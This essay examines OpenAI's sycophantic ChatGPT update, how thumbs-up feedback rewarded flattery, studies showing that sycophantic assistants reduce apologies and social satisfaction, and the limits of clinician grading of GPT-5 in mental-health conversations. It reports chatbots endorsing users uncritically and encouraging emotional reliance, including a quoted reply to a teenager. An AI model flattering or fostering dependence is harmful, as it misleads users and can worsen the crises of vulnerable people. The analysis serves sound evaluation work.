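HH had passed several checks. It generally did well on offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of prompts. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect an assistant that agreed too readily with well-meaning users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

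OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried the new version, HH. The company recorded their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used ChatGPT. According to four employees, users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

The doubts came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before release in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people had identified the problem before release and the company overrode them.

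OpenAI released HH because users who tried it liked it, and later said this was the wrong decision. The testers' doubts rested on an impression, while the numbers were favourable, and the review process did not formally count personality problems as a reason to stop a release.

The A/B test may also have missed a flaw that both models shared. After the withdrawal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, which would include GG. If the test compared HH with GG, the default at the time, users were choosing between two flattering models. Altman's remark also casts doubt on OpenAI's claim, when it restored GG, that the model was "more balanced".

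### How user feedback rewarded flattery

During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce answers with a higher combined score. For HH, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 80%, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.66 to 0.50. With equal weights, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.65 to 0.60. A signal that is useful at a low weight can therefore reverse what the model learns when its weight is increased. OpenAI had tested its changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

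User feedback favours flattery partly because users rate answers before they know how the advice turns out. For example, a user who has quarrelled with their manager might ask at midnight for help with a resignation letter. One answer praises their courage and drafts the letter, while another offers a draft but suggests waiting until morning. The user may give the first answer a thumbs-up, send the letter and regret it a week later, but OpenAI's data would contain only the thumbs-up.

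Tracking how often people return doesn't solve this problem, because someone who depends on the assistant also returns. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, a rise in daily use is poor evidence that users are better off.

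Averages also conceal rare harm. If an update seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users, but only about one person in a test of 10,000.

Preferences can also fail to reveal an improvement. In 2026, OpenAI tested safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, it found that users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries didn't make ordinary conversations worse, but it doesn't show whether the feature protected anyone.

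### Experiments with flattering answers

Two later studies measured both what people preferred and how the preferred answers affected them. In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to recall a real conflict with someone and discuss it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers randomly gave half the participants an assistant that endorsed their actions and the other half one that disapproved.

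On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated the endorsing assistant's answers 0.46 points higher for quality and their own intention to use it again 0.61 points higher. They were also about one point more convinced that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

Some participants may have been in the right, so being less willing to apologise isn't necessarily a harm. Two other experiments dealt with this by asking 1,605 people to imagine being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Willingness to make amends still fell, by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had seen the endorsing answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

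Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so participants may have disliked being criticised more than they liked being flattered. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. In one experiment, 500 people had short conversations about a personal problem with sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o, which were unlabelled. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it had given the most useful advice.

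In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those with an assistant had up to 12 conversations with it. By the end, the group with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. They found no significant difference in time spent with other people. The conversations covered topics where uncritical approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use.

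Detecting a difference of this size with the usual 80% chance takes about 390 people per group, all followed for three weeks. Asking people to vote between two answers can't detect it, however many vote, because they vote before the effect has begun. Different people took part in the two experiments, so the study doesn't show that the people who would choose the sycophantic assistant are the ones it harms.

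### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced that problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results were good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes address the decision that failed in April, but they still depend on managers' willingness to overrule favourable user data.

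In its first statement, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may help when people come to regret an answer, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant over the three weeks and kept rating its conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral one. A measure of long-term satisfaction could still reward flattery. A better measure would include effects outside the chat, such as users' relationships with other people.

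OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a sycophancy score as one of the rewards. On a fixed set of messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the version of GPT-5 that replaced it. In samples of real answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The improvement on real traffic is encouraging, but OpenAI had trained the model to do well on this kind of score, so independent human grading would have been a useful check.

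Some users found GPT-5 cold. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Clinicians' grades for answers to people in distress

OpenAI updated GPT-5 again on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in mental distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners supported this work. It doesn't say how many of them graded answers, and some may only have written ideal answers or given general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers from the new model and earlier ones.

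They judged each answer as desirable or undesirable. The table shows their results beside those of OpenAI's automated graders, which graded a different set of conversations.

| Type of conversation | Answers in clinicians' review | Fall in undesired answers since GPT-4o | Acceptable by automated grading, August → October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 677 | 39% | 27% → 92% |
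| Self-harm and suicide | 630 | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 507 | 42% | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates behind the clinicians' percentages. A fall of 39% could mean that undesired answers dropped from 50% to 30.5%, or from 10% to 6.1%. The starting rate also affects how certain the result is. The three samples add up to 1,814, so they probably include answers from both models. If half of the 677 answers came from each model, and all were independent, a starting rate of 50% would give the 39% fall a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 50%. With a starting rate of 10%, the interval would run from a fall of 64% to a slight rise.

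OpenAI estimated its headline figure, a reduction of 65% to 80%, from real ChatGPT traffic by comparing the October version of GPT-5 with the August one. The figure does not come from the clinicians, who compared the October version with GPT-4o.

The automated graders found much larger improvements than the clinicians did. For psychosis and mania, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. The different starting models don't obviously explain the gap, because outside experts considered GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, which should have left GPT-5 less room for improvement. OpenAI's choice of test cases is a more likely reason. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the new automated tests around cases where its existing models were falling short.

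This kind of selection can make a new model look better than it is. Suppose two models each fail on 100 of 1,000 conversations, with only 20 of those conversations in common. On a test made from the older model's failures, the older model would fail 100% of the time and the newer one 20%, although they are equally safe overall. The effect in OpenAI's test must have been weaker, because the August model passed 27% of the cases about psychosis and mania.

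OpenAI also used its detailed definitions of desired behavior to train the model and to grade it automatically. The clinicians' smaller figures are less precise, but they are probably a better guide to how much professionals would notice.

### What 71–77% agreement leaves out

Clinicians agreed with each other on 71% to 77% of answers, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. These figures are raw agreement. The corresponding kappa depends on how often clinicians marked answers undesired, which OpenAI didn't report. The table gives Cohen's kappa for three possible rates, assuming two clinicians who use the label equally often.

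| Share marked undesired | Agreement by chance | Kappa at 71% agreement | Kappa at 77% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 58% | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 68% | 0.09 | 0.28 |

The same published figure could therefore mean moderate agreement or almost no agreement beyond chance. It also doesn't distinguish minor disagreements between clinicians, such as whether a reply was too long, from serious ones, such as whether it strengthened a delusion.

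Random errors by clinicians would make the improvement look smaller than it was. Suppose that the true rate of undesired answers fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of 75%, and that each clinician independently misjudged 15% of answers. Two clinicians would then agree on about 74.5% of answers, which is in the middle of OpenAI's range, but the measured rates would be 43% and 22%, a drop of only 49%. Such errors could explain part of the gap between the clinicians and the automated graders.

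If the clinicians disagreed because they had different views about good care, as in the study of three psychiatrists who rated answers about mental health, there would be no single true rate. OpenAI would then need to publish each clinician's results, or at least the range from the strictest to the most lenient.

### From difficult cases to everyday use

OpenAI chose the cases because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates don't represent normal traffic. Difficult cases are an efficient way to compare models, because a test can't show which model is better if both do almost perfectly.

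Suppose that 5% of real conversations with people in distress are as hard as the test cases, and that a model fails on 30% of these and 2% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%, about a ninth of the rate on the test. The percentage improvement may also differ between the test and real use. If an update had reduced failures on the hard cases from 50% to 30% without affecting the others, the overall rate would have fallen from 4.4% to 3.4%, a reduction of 23%, compared with 40% on the test.

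To measure the everyday failure rate, OpenAI has to find the relevant conversations, which are rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that caught 90 of those 100 and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other messages would flag about 1,090 in total, of which only 8% would be relevant. Unless people first removed the false alarms, any failure rate calculated from the flagged messages would mostly describe ordinary conversations.

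OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At the 800 million weekly users reported in late 2025, that is about 1.2 million people. Even a low failure rate in ChatGPT's answers would affect thousands of them.

### Evidence from incidents and lawsuits

Two outside tests described by Hill and Valentino-DeVries support the clinicians' finding that GPT-5 is safer than GPT-4o, but they do not confirm how much safer. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to particular conditions, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though still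 weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

In the same investigation, reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show kinds of harm that are worth testing for, and some involved long conversations that a grader of single answers would never see. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases the reporters missed or how many of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

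Lawsuits have similar limits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. PolitiFact's *Chatbots’ ‘friend’-like qualities draw scrutiny* quotes court records in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him he let others see, but that ChatGPT had seen everything. A clinician could reasonably mark that reply undesired for encouraging emotional reliance, but that grade would not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT.

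His conversations about suicide began in March, before HH existed, so they can't show what its A/B test missed or whether the clinicians' grades for the October version of GPT-5 were accurate. To compare incidents before and after an update, researchers would need to know which version each person used and how many people in similar distress used it without harm. A change in the number of lawsuits would be a poor substitute, because people may sue long after the event and publicity may encourage others to sue.

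The lawsuits also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, but the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

Lawsuits may eventually produce better evidence about the grading. A California court is handling a group of cases about GPT-4o together, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that a judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026. If OpenAI has to hand over internal records, they could show what the expert testers wrote about HH before its release and which model users compared it with in the A/B test.
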